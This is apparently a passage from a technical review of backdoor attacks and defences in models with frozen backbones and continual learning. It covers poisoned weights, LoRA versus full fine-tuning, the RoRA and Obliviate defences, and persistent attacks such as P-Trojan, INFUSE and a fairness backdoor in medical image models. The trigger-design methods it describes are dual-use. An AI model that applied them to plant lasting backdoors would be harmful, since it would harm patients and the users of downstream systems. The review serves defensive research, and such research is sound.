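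The missing experiment would repeat the inheritance test after each task in a sequence, with the trigger applied to inputs from every class seen so far. It would show whether the backdoor affects modules the attacker did not prepare for, and whether the model starts assigning triggered inputs to newly learned classes. Most research on backdoors in continual learning has studied other settings. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) follows backdoors through several tasks, but in models whose parameters change along the way. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) freezes the backbone and defends against poisoned task data by giving each task its own small module. It uses a public vision transformer with ImageNet weights and relies on the transformer's features to limit the effect of the poison. If an attacker had tampered with those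 weights, every module in the defence would depend on features from the compromised backbone.

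## Why training small modules leaves a backbone's backdoor in place

The victims in *BADBONE* trained only a prompt, so the poisoned weights never changed. A victim who retrains the whole model on clean data might overwrite the backdoor, just as a network forgets its first task while learning its second. If so, freezing the backbone to preserve a continual learner's old tasks would also preserve the backdoor.

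### Full and partial training compared

In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested language models that classify text. They planted each backdoor by training all of a model's weights on data that included 800 to 1,500 poisoned examples with correct labels, after which the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They then adapted the poisoned models to clean data and compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with training only a low-rank update or a prompt.

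In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's kind of task but doesn't have the victim's data. For example, the attacker might poison the model with one collection of reviews before the victim trains it on SST-2, a different set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In an attack called InSent, which uses a fixed sentence as the trigger, full fine-tuning of LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, cut attack success to 14.19%, while a low-rank update and two kinds of prompt tuning left it at 100%. The paper's text reports a similar result for a third kind, P-tuning v2, but its results table has no LLaMA figure for it.

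Other models, triggers and tasks gave very different results. CR contains customer reviews, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable:

| Model, trigger and task | Full fine-tuning | Low-rank update | P-tuning v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence, SST-2 | 9.35% | 87.09% | 98.64% |
| LLaMA, fixed sentence, SST-2 | 14.19% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA, rare word, SST-2 | 33.66% | 100% | 100% |
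| BERT, rare word, SST-2 | 77.63% | 99.70% | 99.30% |
| LLaMA, rare word, CR | 99.58% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT, sentence structure, CoLA | 23.99% | 16.45% | 44.66% |

Full fine-tuning usually removes more of the backdoor, but it is unreliable, and the result depends on the attacker's data. When the attacker poisoned LLaMA with the same dataset that the victim later used, the fixed-sentence trigger still had a 99.67% success rate after full fine-tuning, compared with 14.19% in the main experiment. Results also vary between methods that train only some parameters. With RoBERTa and the rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 99.96% after P-tuning v1 and 43.78% after P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters.

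Zhao and colleagues don't report how often a clean model gives the attacker's label to triggered text. This matters most on CoLA, where the target label means "unacceptable". Inserting a trigger word or sentence can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable, so even a clean model might give the attacker's label. After full fine-tuning, several attacks on CoLA still had success rates at or near 100%, but without this control it is unclear how much of that the backdoor caused.

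### The calculation for a single layer

A calculation for a single layer does not support the obvious explanation for the gap, which is that full fine-tuning can rewrite the weights that carry the backdoor while a small module cannot.

Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on a clean input $x_i$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by

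$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_i g_i x_i^\top$$

If the trigger adds a vector $t$ to the input, the layer's response to the trigger changes by

$$\Delta W\, t = -\eta \sum_i g_i\,(x_i \cdot t)$$

When every clean input is orthogonal to $t$, all the products $x_i \cdot t$ are zero, so no amount of training changes $Wt$, even though every weight is free to move. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) derived the same property in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* while studying accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The property holds exactly only for plain gradient descent. Weight decay, for instance, would slowly shrink all the weights, and with them the response to the trigger.

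A low-rank update keeps $W$ fixed and trains $BA$. Usually $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero. The gradient for $A$ is also built from the clean inputs, so $At$ keeps its random starting value, $A_0t$. Meanwhile $B$ grows as it learns the task, and the response to the trigger becomes

$$(W + BA)\,t = Wt + BA_0t$$

The extra term is an accident of initialisation, and it is as likely to strengthen the backdoor as to weaken it.

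For example, take a layer with weights $(1, -5)$ and a single output that is positive for the correct label and negative for the attacker's. Clean inputs are $(1, 0)$ and the trigger adds $(0, 1)$, so a clean input scores 1 and a triggered one scores $-4$. Suppose clean training raises the first weight to 1.8. With full fine-tuning, the weights become $(1.8, -5)$ and the triggered input scores $-3.2$. A rank-1 update that starts at $A = (0.6, 0.8)$ can reach the same first weight with $B = 0.8$ and $A = (1.0, 0.8)$. Then $BA = (0.8, 0.64)$, and the triggered input scores $-2.56$. If $A$ had started at $(0.6, -0.8)$, the score would have been $-3.84$. The triggered input gets the attacker's label in all three cases, so full fine-tuning is no better than the rank-1 update at removing the backdoor here.

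### Overlap between triggered and clean features

A second layer changes the result. Let the first layer compute the features $Hx$ and the second compute the score $v \cdot Hx$, and let $e_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the score on $x_i$. If the clean inputs are orthogonal to $t$, training still leaves $Ht$ unchanged, but it also changes $v$. In the first step, the score that the trigger contributes changes by

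$$-\eta \sum_i e_i\,(Hx_i)\cdot(Ht)$$

This can be large even when every $x_i \cdot t$ is zero, because the first layer may give different inputs similar features. Such similarity is likely in a language model. Clean training never updates the input vector of a trigger word that is absent from the data, but attention mixes that vector with its neighbours, and later layers process the mixture with the same weights they use for ordinary sentences. Full fine-tuning changes all of those weights.

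Clean training pushes triggered inputs towards the labels of classes with similar features. This can weaken the backdoor, but if the triggered inputs resemble the target class, clean examples of that class reinforce the attacker's label.

In experiments on images that fit this account, updating every weight was neither necessary nor sufficient to remove a backdoor. For *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) poisoned different shares of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet18 on each version. When they poisoned 10% of the images, using a blended pattern as the trigger, the features of triggered images were clearly separate from those of the target class, and retraining only the final classifier cut attack success below 5%. When they poisoned 1% with the same trigger, the two sets of features were mixed, and attack success was still 82.36%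 after they fine-tuned the whole network. It fell to 8.50% when they replaced the classifier with a random one, froze it and trained the layers below, which also lowered accuracy by about three points.

A more recent attack is further evidence that retraining the poisoned weights may not be enough to remove a backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker alters only a network's fully connected layers, and the defender fine-tunes those layers on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. After 20 passes through the data, attack success was still above 99% in a vision transformer and a small convolutional network, but it fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet18. The convolutional network recovered most of its lost clean accuracy after one pass, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

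### The strength and direction of an update

*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) looks for conditions under which a low-rank update can override a backdoor. In this analysis, the update only has to raise the correct label's score enough to outweigh the trigger's effect, without finding and canceling the weights behind the backdoor.

They consider a linear classifier with the weights $W + s\,\Delta W$, where $\Delta W = BA$ and $s$ is a scaling factor. The margin is the correct label's score minus the score of the attacker's label, so the backdoor works when the margin on a triggered input is negative. They measure the strength of a matrix by its largest singular value, $\sigma$, which is the most by which it can lengthen any vector. The margin on a triggered input becomes positive when

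$$s > s^* = \frac{\rho_{\text{bd}}}{\rho_{\text{cl}} - \rho_{\text{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

The three $\rho$ terms describe alignment and range from 0 to 1. The term $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ is the backdoor's strength relative to the whole matrix, $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is the part of the update's strength that favours the correct label on clean inputs, and $\rho_{\text{tr}}$ is the most that adding the trigger can change the update's contribution to the margin. The formula applies only if $\rho_{\text{cl}}$ is larger than $\rho_{\text{tr}}$.

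The proof mistakenly uses $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ as an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. Setting $\rho_{\text{bd}}$ to 1, its largest possible value, fixes the error and makes the threshold more conservative.

Suppose the backbone's matrix is 20 times as strong as the update, with $\rho_{\text{cl}} = 0.6$, $\rho_{\text{tr}} = 0.2$ and $\rho_{\text{bd}} = 1$. The threshold is then $20 / 0.4 = 50$. Luong and Chen normally train with a scale of 2 for BERT and RoBERTa and 1 for LLaMA, so an update like this would fall far short. The formula does not include the rank, so even a rank-1 update could pass the threshold if it were strong enough and pointed in the right direction.

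In BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values of the trained updates were far smaller than those of the backbone's matrices. The updates may also do little to strengthen the prediction of the correct label, because the attacker's preparation means the poisoned models can already do most of the task. One poisoned BERT classified 86% of the customer reviews correctly before any fine-tuning on them.

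The best evidence that an update's strength matters comes from an experiment that multiplied a trained LLaMA update by increasingly large factors. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply, although the update's rank did not change. At a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell, so scaling alone is a crude remedy.

Results from other low-rank methods also suggest that low rank is not why the backdoor survives. With the rare-word trigger in BERT on SST-2, three LoRA variants left attack success between 35% and 56%, compared with 77.63% after full fine-tuning. With the fixed-sentence trigger, the same variants left it at 99.89% or more. The comparison with full fine-tuning is rough because that figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, while the figures for the variants are the best of several runs by Luong and Chen. They did not test whether raising the rank of an ordinary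 low-rank update would help.

A study of ordinary forgetting also suggests that the main protection comes from freezing weights rather than from low rank. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained BERT on four language tasks in sequence, without backdoors. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with a low-rank update. In further tests, forgetting dropped markedly once more than about 95% of the weights were frozen, and training only the classifier did almost as well as a low-rank update. The low-rank models also learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5% against 64.5%.

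The formula describes one linear layer, so it can't predict when a backdoor will disappear from a deep network. It does suggest how to change the training of a small module.

### Training a stronger low-rank update

Luong and Chen propose a modified method called RoRA. During training, it randomly drops about a tenth of the backbone's weights at each step, so that the update has to learn more of the task itself. It also adds a penalty to the loss:

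$$\Omega(A,B) = \|U^\top B\|_F^2 + \|AV\|_F^2$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are singular vectors of the backbone's matrix, and the subscript $F$ means that each term sums the squares of a matrix's entries. The penalty is meant to keep the update away from directions the backbone already uses, which may include those of the trigger. This only makes sense if $U$ and $V$ contain only some of the singular vectors, such as the strongest, because with a complete set the penalty would just shrink $A$ and $B$.

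After training, RoRA scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the backbone's matrix. In the example above, this would give a scale of 20, still below the threshold of 50. The method therefore relies on the first two changes to improve the update's alignment.

| Model, trigger and task | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RoRA | Clean accuracy, LoRA | Clean accuracy, RoRA |
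|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word, SST-2 | 99.70% | 7.48% | 92.00% | 92.46% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence, SST-2 | 87.09% | 17.05% | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| LLaMA, rare word, SST-2 | 100% | 2.31% | 95.94% | 93.74% |
| BERT, fixed sentence, CoLA | 100% | 60.06% | 80.66% | 81.88% |
| RoBERTa, fixed sentence, CoLA | 99.81% | 74.90% | 82.39% | 79.39% |

RoRA works well on SST-2 but much less well against the fixed-sentence trigger on CoLA. Some of that trigger's remaining success on CoLA may not come from the backdoor, since the inserted sentence could itself make the text linguistically unacceptable. The rare-word trigger seems different, because RoRA cut its success rate on CoLA to 4.85% with BERT, so the word alone did not lead the repaired model to reject most sentences.

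Most of the benefit comes from dropping backbone weights. With LLaMA and the fixed-sentence trigger on SST-2, this step alone cut attack success to 12.76%, while the penalty alone left it at 98.35%. However, the dropout rate needs careful tuning. Against the rare-word trigger, using a rate of 5% instead of 10% left LLaMA's attack success at 54.13%. At 30%, clean accuracy fell to 88.63% and attack success rose sharply.

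A defender who uses RoRA needs clean training data and access to the backbone's weights, but doesn't need to know the trigger. But without triggered examples, the defender would have trouble noticing that the dropout rate is too low, because clean accuracy stays high. Luong and Chen leave attacks designed to defeat RoRA to future work, and they adapt each model to only one task. In a system such as O-LoRA, which adds the updates from all tasks, several updates as strong as the backbone might interfere with one another. The penalty separates each update from the backbone but not from the other updates, so it doesn't address this interference.

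### Using persistence to detect triggered inputs

Zhao and colleagues instead leave the backdoor in place and use it to detect triggered inputs. They train a second small module over the poisoned backbone, using clean examples with randomly assigned labels. The module can't learn anything useful about ordinary inputs, so with two classes its confidence on them stays close to 50%. Since the trigger never appears in this training, its link to the attacker's label survives, and triggered inputs still produce high confidence. The system rejects any input that the second module classifies with confidence above a threshold, usually 70%, and sends the rest to the normal classifier.

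When LLaMA was trained on SST-2 with a low-rank update and the trigger was the fixed sentence, this method cut attack success from 100% to zero, while clean accuracy fell from 96.10% to 94.51%. In the same test on BERT, attack success fell only to 17.82%, and clean accuracy dropped by six points because the detector rejected too many ordinary inputs. Triggers based on sentence structure were harder to detect, and one such attack on LLaMA still succeeded 50.17% of the time. In a BERT model that contained both word and sentence triggers, the method cut attack success from 100% to 4.95%. On a clean BERT with a low-rank update, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

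The defender does not need to know the trigger, but does need clean inputs from the task and enough computing power to run a second module on every input. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and would therefore have reason to make the backdoor's predictions less confident.

Some existing attacks defeat the detector. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested it against backdoors that target a model's features and are not tied to any label. On RoBERTa with a low-rank update, one such attack, NeuBA, still succeeded 99.77% of the time, even after they tuned the detector's threshold. These attacks do not reliably make the classifier more confident on triggered inputs. The detector did stop another of them, POR, completely in some settings.

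All these tests involve a single task. In a class-incremental system, confidence on ordinary inputs would probably fall as the number of classes grows, so the operator would have to keep adjusting the threshold. Without stored data, the operator could train each new detector only on inputs from the current task.

### Amplifying the module and evening out attention

Unlike BadBone, the attacks that Kim and colleagues study don't require the attacker to anticipate the victim's task, which makes them more relevant to a continual learner whose later tasks are unknown. In POR and NeuBA, the attacker trains the backbone to produce a fixed summary vector for any text that contains a given trigger. The attacker doesn't know which label a victim's classifier will assign to that vector, but can prepare several triggers with different vectors and see which ones are useful.

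Kim and colleagues used six triggers and adapted the poisoned RoBERTa separately to film reviews, news topics and hate speech. They counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers caused an error on a text that a clean model classified correctly. By this measure, POR succeeded 100% of the time on all three tasks, whether they trained adapter layers, a low-rank update or prompt vectors in every layer. One poisoned backbone can therefore affect modules for several tasks that the attacker did not foresee, although these experiments don't show what happens when one classifier covers all the tasks.

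Their defence, Obliviate, adds two terms to the loss while the victim trains the module:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda_{\text{amp}} \sum_p \|W_p\|_2 + \lambda_{\text{reg}} \sum_h \|a_h\|_2$$

The first new term rewards larger weights $W_p$ in the added layers, so that the module has more influence relative to the poisoned backbone. Luong and Chen later similarly advised strengthening the update, but Obliviate does this during training.

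The second term acts on attention, which sets how much each word contributes to the model's summary of a text. Kim and colleagues found that trigger words received unusually high attention scores. Each set of scores $a_h$ adds up to 1, so its length is smallest when the scores are equal. With four words, the scores $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$ have a length of 0.5, while $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ have a length of about 0.72. Penalising the length discourages the model from relying on any single word. The module learns this from clean text, and the effect carries over to text with a trigger.

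In Kim and colleagues' experiments on RoBERTa, attack success fell from about 87.4% to 3.8%, averaged over three attacks, three kinds of module and three tasks. They report this as an 83.6% reduction, but the figure is in percentage points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points on average. On BERT, attack success fell by 72.6 points and accuracy by 1.67.

The two terms help against different attacks. With adapter layers on SST-2, removing the amplification term raised NeuBA's success rate from 4.79% to 40.48%. Removing the attention term raised the rate for BadPre, another attack that doesn't target a particular task, from 2.75% to 13.38%.

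Some attacks still succeed despite the defense. POR succeeded 55.83% of the time against a defended BERT with a low-rank update on SST-2. Triggers based on sentence structure succeeded between 31% and 43% of the time, probably because they don't depend on any one word. The amplification term also has no natural stopping point, so training for too long can damage the model. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues keep the standard training schedule for each kind of module.

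To use Obliviate, a defender needs clean labelled data for the task but no knowledge of the attack. Kim and colleagues choose the largest settings for the two terms that can be used without lowering accuracy on clean validation data by more than two points. An operator can follow this rule without triggered examples, which makes Obliviate easier to tune than RoRA. It is also fairly safe to use on a backbone that turns out to be clean, where it lowered accuracy on SST-2 by at most 1.31 points.

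Of the three remedies, only Obliviate was tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Kim and colleagues modified POR to strengthen the backbone's weights and to spread attention more evenly on poisoned text. The defence still held attack success to between 4.78% and 10.62% on RoBERTa and SST-2. One of these results is weaker evidence for the defence, because the modified attack succeeded only 66.33% of the time against an undefended low-rank update. The tests covered only one task and don't show what an attacker could do by simulating a victim who trains with Obliviate.

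Kim and colleagues always start from a fresh module, so their results don't show whether the protection lasts through later tasks. In a system with one frozen module per task, the operator could apply Obliviate to each new module without changing the old ones. Any module trained before the operator adopted the defence would remain vulnerable, because later training never updates it. (The reverse problem, a suspect adapter on a trusted backbone, is the subject of *LoRA-Patch* (2026).)

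Neither RoRA nor Obliviate can protect prompt selection in a prompt pool such as L2P's, because the backbone computes the query before any prompt is attached.

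## Whether further tasks erase a backdoor

The tests of RoRA and Obliviate stopped after one round of clean training, but a continual learner goes through many. Freezing weights seems to help a backdoor last, since low-rank training left intact a LLaMA backdoor that full fine-tuning mostly removed, but it isn't the only factor. Ordinary backdoors often fade when a learner keeps updating its whole network, yet some attacks last even then, and some backdoors have faded although the victim trained only low-rank updates.

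### Networks that keep changing

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani trained image classifiers on sequences of tasks without freezing a backbone. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet18 on Split CIFAR-10, which has five tasks of two classes each. They planted a backdoor in the first task using three existing attacks: BadNets, an attack whose trigger varies between images, and a clean-label attack. The later tasks contained no poisoned data. Heat maps for a picture of a dog with the trigger added showed that the trigger at first had the most influence on the model's answer, which was "cat". After two or three more tasks, the dog's face had the most influence, and the model classified the picture correctly.

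The average success rates over the five tasks are less dramatic, at 73 to 75%, because they include the early tasks, when the attacks still worked. For example, success rates of 100, 90, 75, 60 and 50% would average 75%, even though the final 50% is no better than guessing when each task has two classes.

Guo and colleagues then looked for parts of the network that later tasks leave alone. After the first task, they ranked neurons by Fisher information, which estimates how much a weight $\theta_p$ matters to the task from the squared gradient of the loss $\ell$:

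$$F_p = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_p}\right)^2\right]$$

They followed 200 of the highest-ranked neurons and 200 random ones through four more tasks. The mean weight change was 0.05 for the highest-ranked neurons and 0.36 for the random ones. The tasks mostly used different neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two, so later training made little change to the neurons that the first task depended on.

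Their *latent task backdoor* uses this. The attacker controls the training of one task and ties the trigger to that task's important neurons, while all other tasks are trained cleanly. When Guo and colleagues used random neurons instead, the attack began to fail at the second task. Their other attack, the *blind task backdoor*, alters the training code to add triggered examples and an extra loss term. Because the same code trains every task, it can plant the backdoor again each time. Its average success rate of 92% is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor survives clean training on later tasks.

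The latent attack was tested with six continual-learning algorithms. Four use regularisation, which limits how much new training can change what the network has learned. Synaptic intelligence and elastic weight consolidation penalise changes to important weights, learning without forgetting penalises changes to the model's old predictions, and context-dependent gating switches on different neurons for each task. The other two use replay: A-GEM stores real examples, and deep generative replay trains a second network to imitate them. With ResNet18, attack success averaged 90.8% for the regularisation methods and 89.4% for the replay methods, and the lowest single result was 82.02%.

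The similar averages are surprising because replay lets the weights change much more. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the measured change in the weights was 9.52 with A-GEM and 3.93 with elastic weight consolidation. The total change seems to matter less than whether it reaches the neurons that carry the trigger, although the attacker also compensated by using more neurons against the replay methods.

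The longest text experiment had ten tasks, made from newsgroup posts on 20 subjects. The trigger was the name of a baseball player, Ray Lankford, added to posts about hockey so that the model would file them under baseball. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% and was still 85% after the last task. However, a baseball player's name is evidence that a post is about baseball, so a clean model might make some of the same mistakes.

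Guo and colleagues also tested two defences, each against a version of the attack with a loss term added to evade it. SentiNet looks for an image region that produces the same label when pasted onto other pictures, and I-BAU searches for small perturbations that cause errors and retrains the model to resist them. Attack success fell from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and to 88% with I-BAU. These results apply to an attacker who knows which defence the operator will use, and the defences might do better against the unmodified attack.

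### Stable neurons when classes accumulate

These experiments used a task-based setting rather than a class-incremental one. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that important neurons do not stay stable in class-incremental learning. This is probably because the model must distinguish each new class from all the old ones, which may require changing the features that the old classes depend on.

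The paper's own attack, PBTO, relies on shallow layers, those closest to the input, where the paper finds that class-incremental models preserve knowledge of earlier tasks. The attacker trains a substitute model on a sequence of similar tasks and saves its weights during training. The attacker then searches for a single trigger that works on every saved version and makes the response to it depend on the shallow layers. PBTO's final success rate stayed high on all the benchmarks tested, while the success rates of earlier attacks fell substantially.

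Guo and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern in their network for handwritten digits, where five of the six algorithms changed the weights in earlier layers more than those in the last layer. The two findings can both be true, since a layer's weights can change while its function stays much the same, and the networks and settings differ. Still, shallow layers may not be stable in every architecture.

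PBTO's trigger, like other optimised triggers, should be tested on a clean model. If the backbone is frozen, neither poisoned task data nor later tasks can change its shallow layers. The trigger would have to use features that those layers already compute, and the link to the attacker's label would have to form in a prompt, an adapter or the classifier.

A backdoor can survive further training even when its success rate falls. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied language models that act through software tools, and found that later fine-tuning could erase the link between trigger and action, weaken it or leave it intact. In other cases the model still recognised the trigger but performed a different action, much as a new truck class took over the trigger in the earlier example.

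### Clean training that reinforces the backdoor

An attacker can also choose the trigger so that ordinary training strengthens its effect. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called P-Trojan. The researchers planted it in three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using film-review sentences from SST-2. When a sentence contains the trigger, the model refuses to answer.

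To see how clean training could help, let $g_c$ be the gradient of the clean loss and $g_b$ the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger works. A small step of clean training moves the weights by $-\eta g_c$ and changes the backdoor loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_b \cdot g_c = -\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\,c$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. If $c$ is positive, a step that improves the clean task also improves the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make $c$ large. It measures the gradients at the output of the model's last layer, since comparing them across billions of weights would be expensive and less informative.

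Over a longer stretch of training, the gradients change and this approximation becomes less reliable. Cui and colleagues give an upper limit on the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_b$ after an update $\delta$ whose length is at most $\Delta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_b(\theta + \delta) \le \mathcal{L}_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon \Delta G\, c$$

Here $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are constants that depend on the model. The limit is lower than the original loss only if $c > \beta\Delta / (2\upsilon G)$. For example, if $\beta = 1$, $\Delta = 0.8$ and $\upsilon G = 1$, the threshold for $c$ is 0.4. A similarity of $c = 0.6$ lowers the limit by $0.48 - 0.32 = 0.16$, and a similarity of $c = 0.2$ raises it by the same amount. Cui and colleagues conclude that perfectly aligned gradients would prevent the backdoor loss from rising, but under their formula this holds only if the update is short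 enough.

The measured similarities fit this account. An ordinary trigger made of rare words had a similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. Two triggers are too few to establish a relationship, and P-Trojan's trigger might have lasted simply because it was optimised. A third trigger, which Cui and colleagues optimised to produce the refusal without regard to gradient similarity, helps to separate these explanations. Its success rate started at 100% in all three models, fell to 91%, 4% and 77% after the clean SST-2 round, and was 15%, 17% and 29% after further training on mathematics and programming. P-Trojan's success rate was 99 to 100% throughout.

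BadActs, a detector that examines the model's internal activations, flagged 99% of inputs containing P-Trojan's trigger, but also 10% of ordinary inputs. Cui and colleagues consider this false-alarm rate a serious limitation. It may be acceptable where a flagged input only gets a second check.

Other attacks also prepare the model for later training. *Flatness aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, 2024) has the attacker use continual-learning methods to move the backdoored model into a flat region of the loss, where weight changes have less effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measures attack success after clean supervised fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning. Its own attack, PersistBD, refines the backdoored model before release so that the backdoor survives both stages.

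### Components that fine-tuning barely changes

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of stable neurons to whole components of models that control robots. Such a model combines a vision network, a language model and an "action head" that turns their output into movements. The researchers fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each component's weights and activations changed. The vision network, the language model and the layer connecting them changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the part that processes the robot's own position. Their attack, INFUSE, trains only the stable components on poisoned demonstrations, with an everyday object such as a blue mug as the trigger.

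They planted the backdoor in OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on clean data from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. INFUSE's average success rate was 95.3%, and that of an earlier attack, BadVLA, was 31.7%. BadVLA assumes that the attacker can influence the victim's fine-tuning, so this test puts it at a disadvantage. A comparison within INFUSE is more informative:

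| Components poisoned | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only those that change little | 95.3% |
| All | 42.2% |
| Only those that change a lot | 10.8% |

Attack success here means that the robot fails its task when the mug is present. It does not have to make a particular movement. Suppose the poisoned robot completes 2.0% of tasks with the mug in view and 95.6% without it, and a normal robot completes 96.2% and 96.9%. The success rate is

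$$\left(1 - \frac{2.0}{96.2}\right) \times \frac{95.6}{96.9} \approx 96.6\%$$

so the attack loses credit if it also harms ordinary performance. With a physical robot arm, INFUSE scored 79.8% and BadVLA 36.6%.

INFUSE can succeed as long as the victim's training leaves some components nearly unchanged, even if none are deliberately frozen. A frozen backbone is the extreme case. Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders look for components that change unusually little during fine-tuning, but that signal would be useless in a system that freezes its backbone on purpose. They also reset a fifth of the model's components, which left attack success at 90.4%. Each experiment involved only one round of clean training, so it is unclear how well INFUSE would work over a sequence of tasks.

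### A backdoor that harms one group

*Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) studies systems closer to those considered here. It follows a backdoor through two rounds of continual learning in multimodal models that answer questions about images, and the victims mainly train low-rank updates. In the main experiment, the model diagnoses skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection. The trigger combines a perturbation spread over the whole image with text added to the question. When the trigger is present, the attacker wants the model to misdiagnose women's lesions as melanoma but still diagnose men's correctly. Without the trigger, the model should treat both groups alike, so an ordinary fairness audit would find nothing wrong.

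They measure the harm as the difference in accuracy between the two groups on triggered images:

$$\text{Bias} = |A_{\text{men}} - A_{\text{women}}|$$

When the attacker released the poisoned LLaVA, a model with 7 billion weights, its accuracy on triggered images was 60.47% for men and 11.31% for women, a gap of 49.16 percentage points. Luo and Shu also calculate the gap on clean images to check that the backdoor stays hidden.

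This measure can miss serious harm. Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller model, had a gap of only 16.54 points on triggered images after two rounds of low-rank training. But its overall accuracy was 10.48% on those images and 54.29% on clean ones, so the trigger sharply lowered accuracy for both groups. The measure also doesn't show which group does better, so it can understate the trigger's effect. On chest X-rays, where the attack targets men, LLaVA ended with a gap of 5.21 points in men's favour on clean images and 14.42 points in women's favour on triggered ones, a shift of almost 20 points.

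The first of the attack's two parts trains the model to treat the trigger differently for men and women. For images of men that contain the trigger, training keeps the model's internal features close to those of the clean versions. For images of women, it pushes the features away from those of the clean versions and gathers them into a tight cluster. Luo and Shu expect later training to move such a cluster as a unit, whereas scattered features would drift apart and the backdoor would be erased.

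In the second part, the attacker simulates the victim's continual learning. They fine-tune the poisoned model on clean data from a related task, adjust the trigger to work on the changed model, and repeat this for further tasks. Then they plant the backdoor with the final trigger. The attacker needs to know the general field, such as dermatology, but not the victim's data or learning method.

The victim used one of four learning methods: naive LoRA, O-LoRA, experience replay or SEFE. Naive LoRA trains a low-rank update on each new stage with no protection against forgetting, while SEFE is a more recent method designed to reduce forgetting in multimodal models. The stages covered different parts of the body but shared the same set of diagnoses, which makes this domain-incremental learning. There was therefore no new class that could take over the trigger, as there could be in a class-incremental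 system.

For comparison, Luo and Shu adapted two earlier fairness attacks, TrojFair and BadFair, that make no preparation for later training. The table gives the gap on triggered images in percentage points:

| Attack and learning method | At release | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and Shu's attack, naive LoRA | 49.16 | 30.04 | 30.90 |
| Luo and Shu's attack, O-LoRA | 49.16 | 32.64 | 27.55 |
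| Luo and Shu's attack, SEFE | 49.16 | 27.97 | 32.95 |
| TrojFair, naive LoRA | 64.30 | 16.20 | 8.82 |
| TrojFair, O-LoRA | 64.30 | 14.13 | 9.71 |
| BadFair, naive LoRA | 55.65 | 9.50 | 6.40 |

The TrojFair and BadFair backdoors were stronger at first but had mostly faded after two rounds, even though the victim trained only low-rank updates. Low-rank training therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor persists.

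Luo and Shu's attack persisted through further training, but it weakened and became more selective. At release, the trigger lowered accuracy by 72.6 points for women and 15.1 for men. After two rounds of naive LoRA, the drops were 33.8 points for women and 2.3 for men. On clean images, the gap between the groups shrank from 8.35 points at release to between 0.62 and 1.47 after two rounds, so an audit of the downloaded model would have been more likely to find something odd than a later audit.

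Both parts of the attack helped the backdoor persist. With naive LoRA, the final gap was 18.41 points without the simulation and 24.24 without feature shaping. The form of the trigger mattered more. A perturbation over the whole image left a gap of 30.90 points, compared with 11.21 for a border and 9.47 for a small patch. Luo and Shu's main results do not include a clean-model control for the optimised whole-image pattern.

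The setup is ambiguous about whether the victim's data were poisoned. Under the threat model, the attacker has no access to these data, but the dataset description says that 10% of the training data was poisoned "at each stage". If this included the victim's two rounds, the experiment would not measure persistence. The collapse of TrojFair and BadFair suggests that the later data were clean, because fresh poison should have kept those attacks working.

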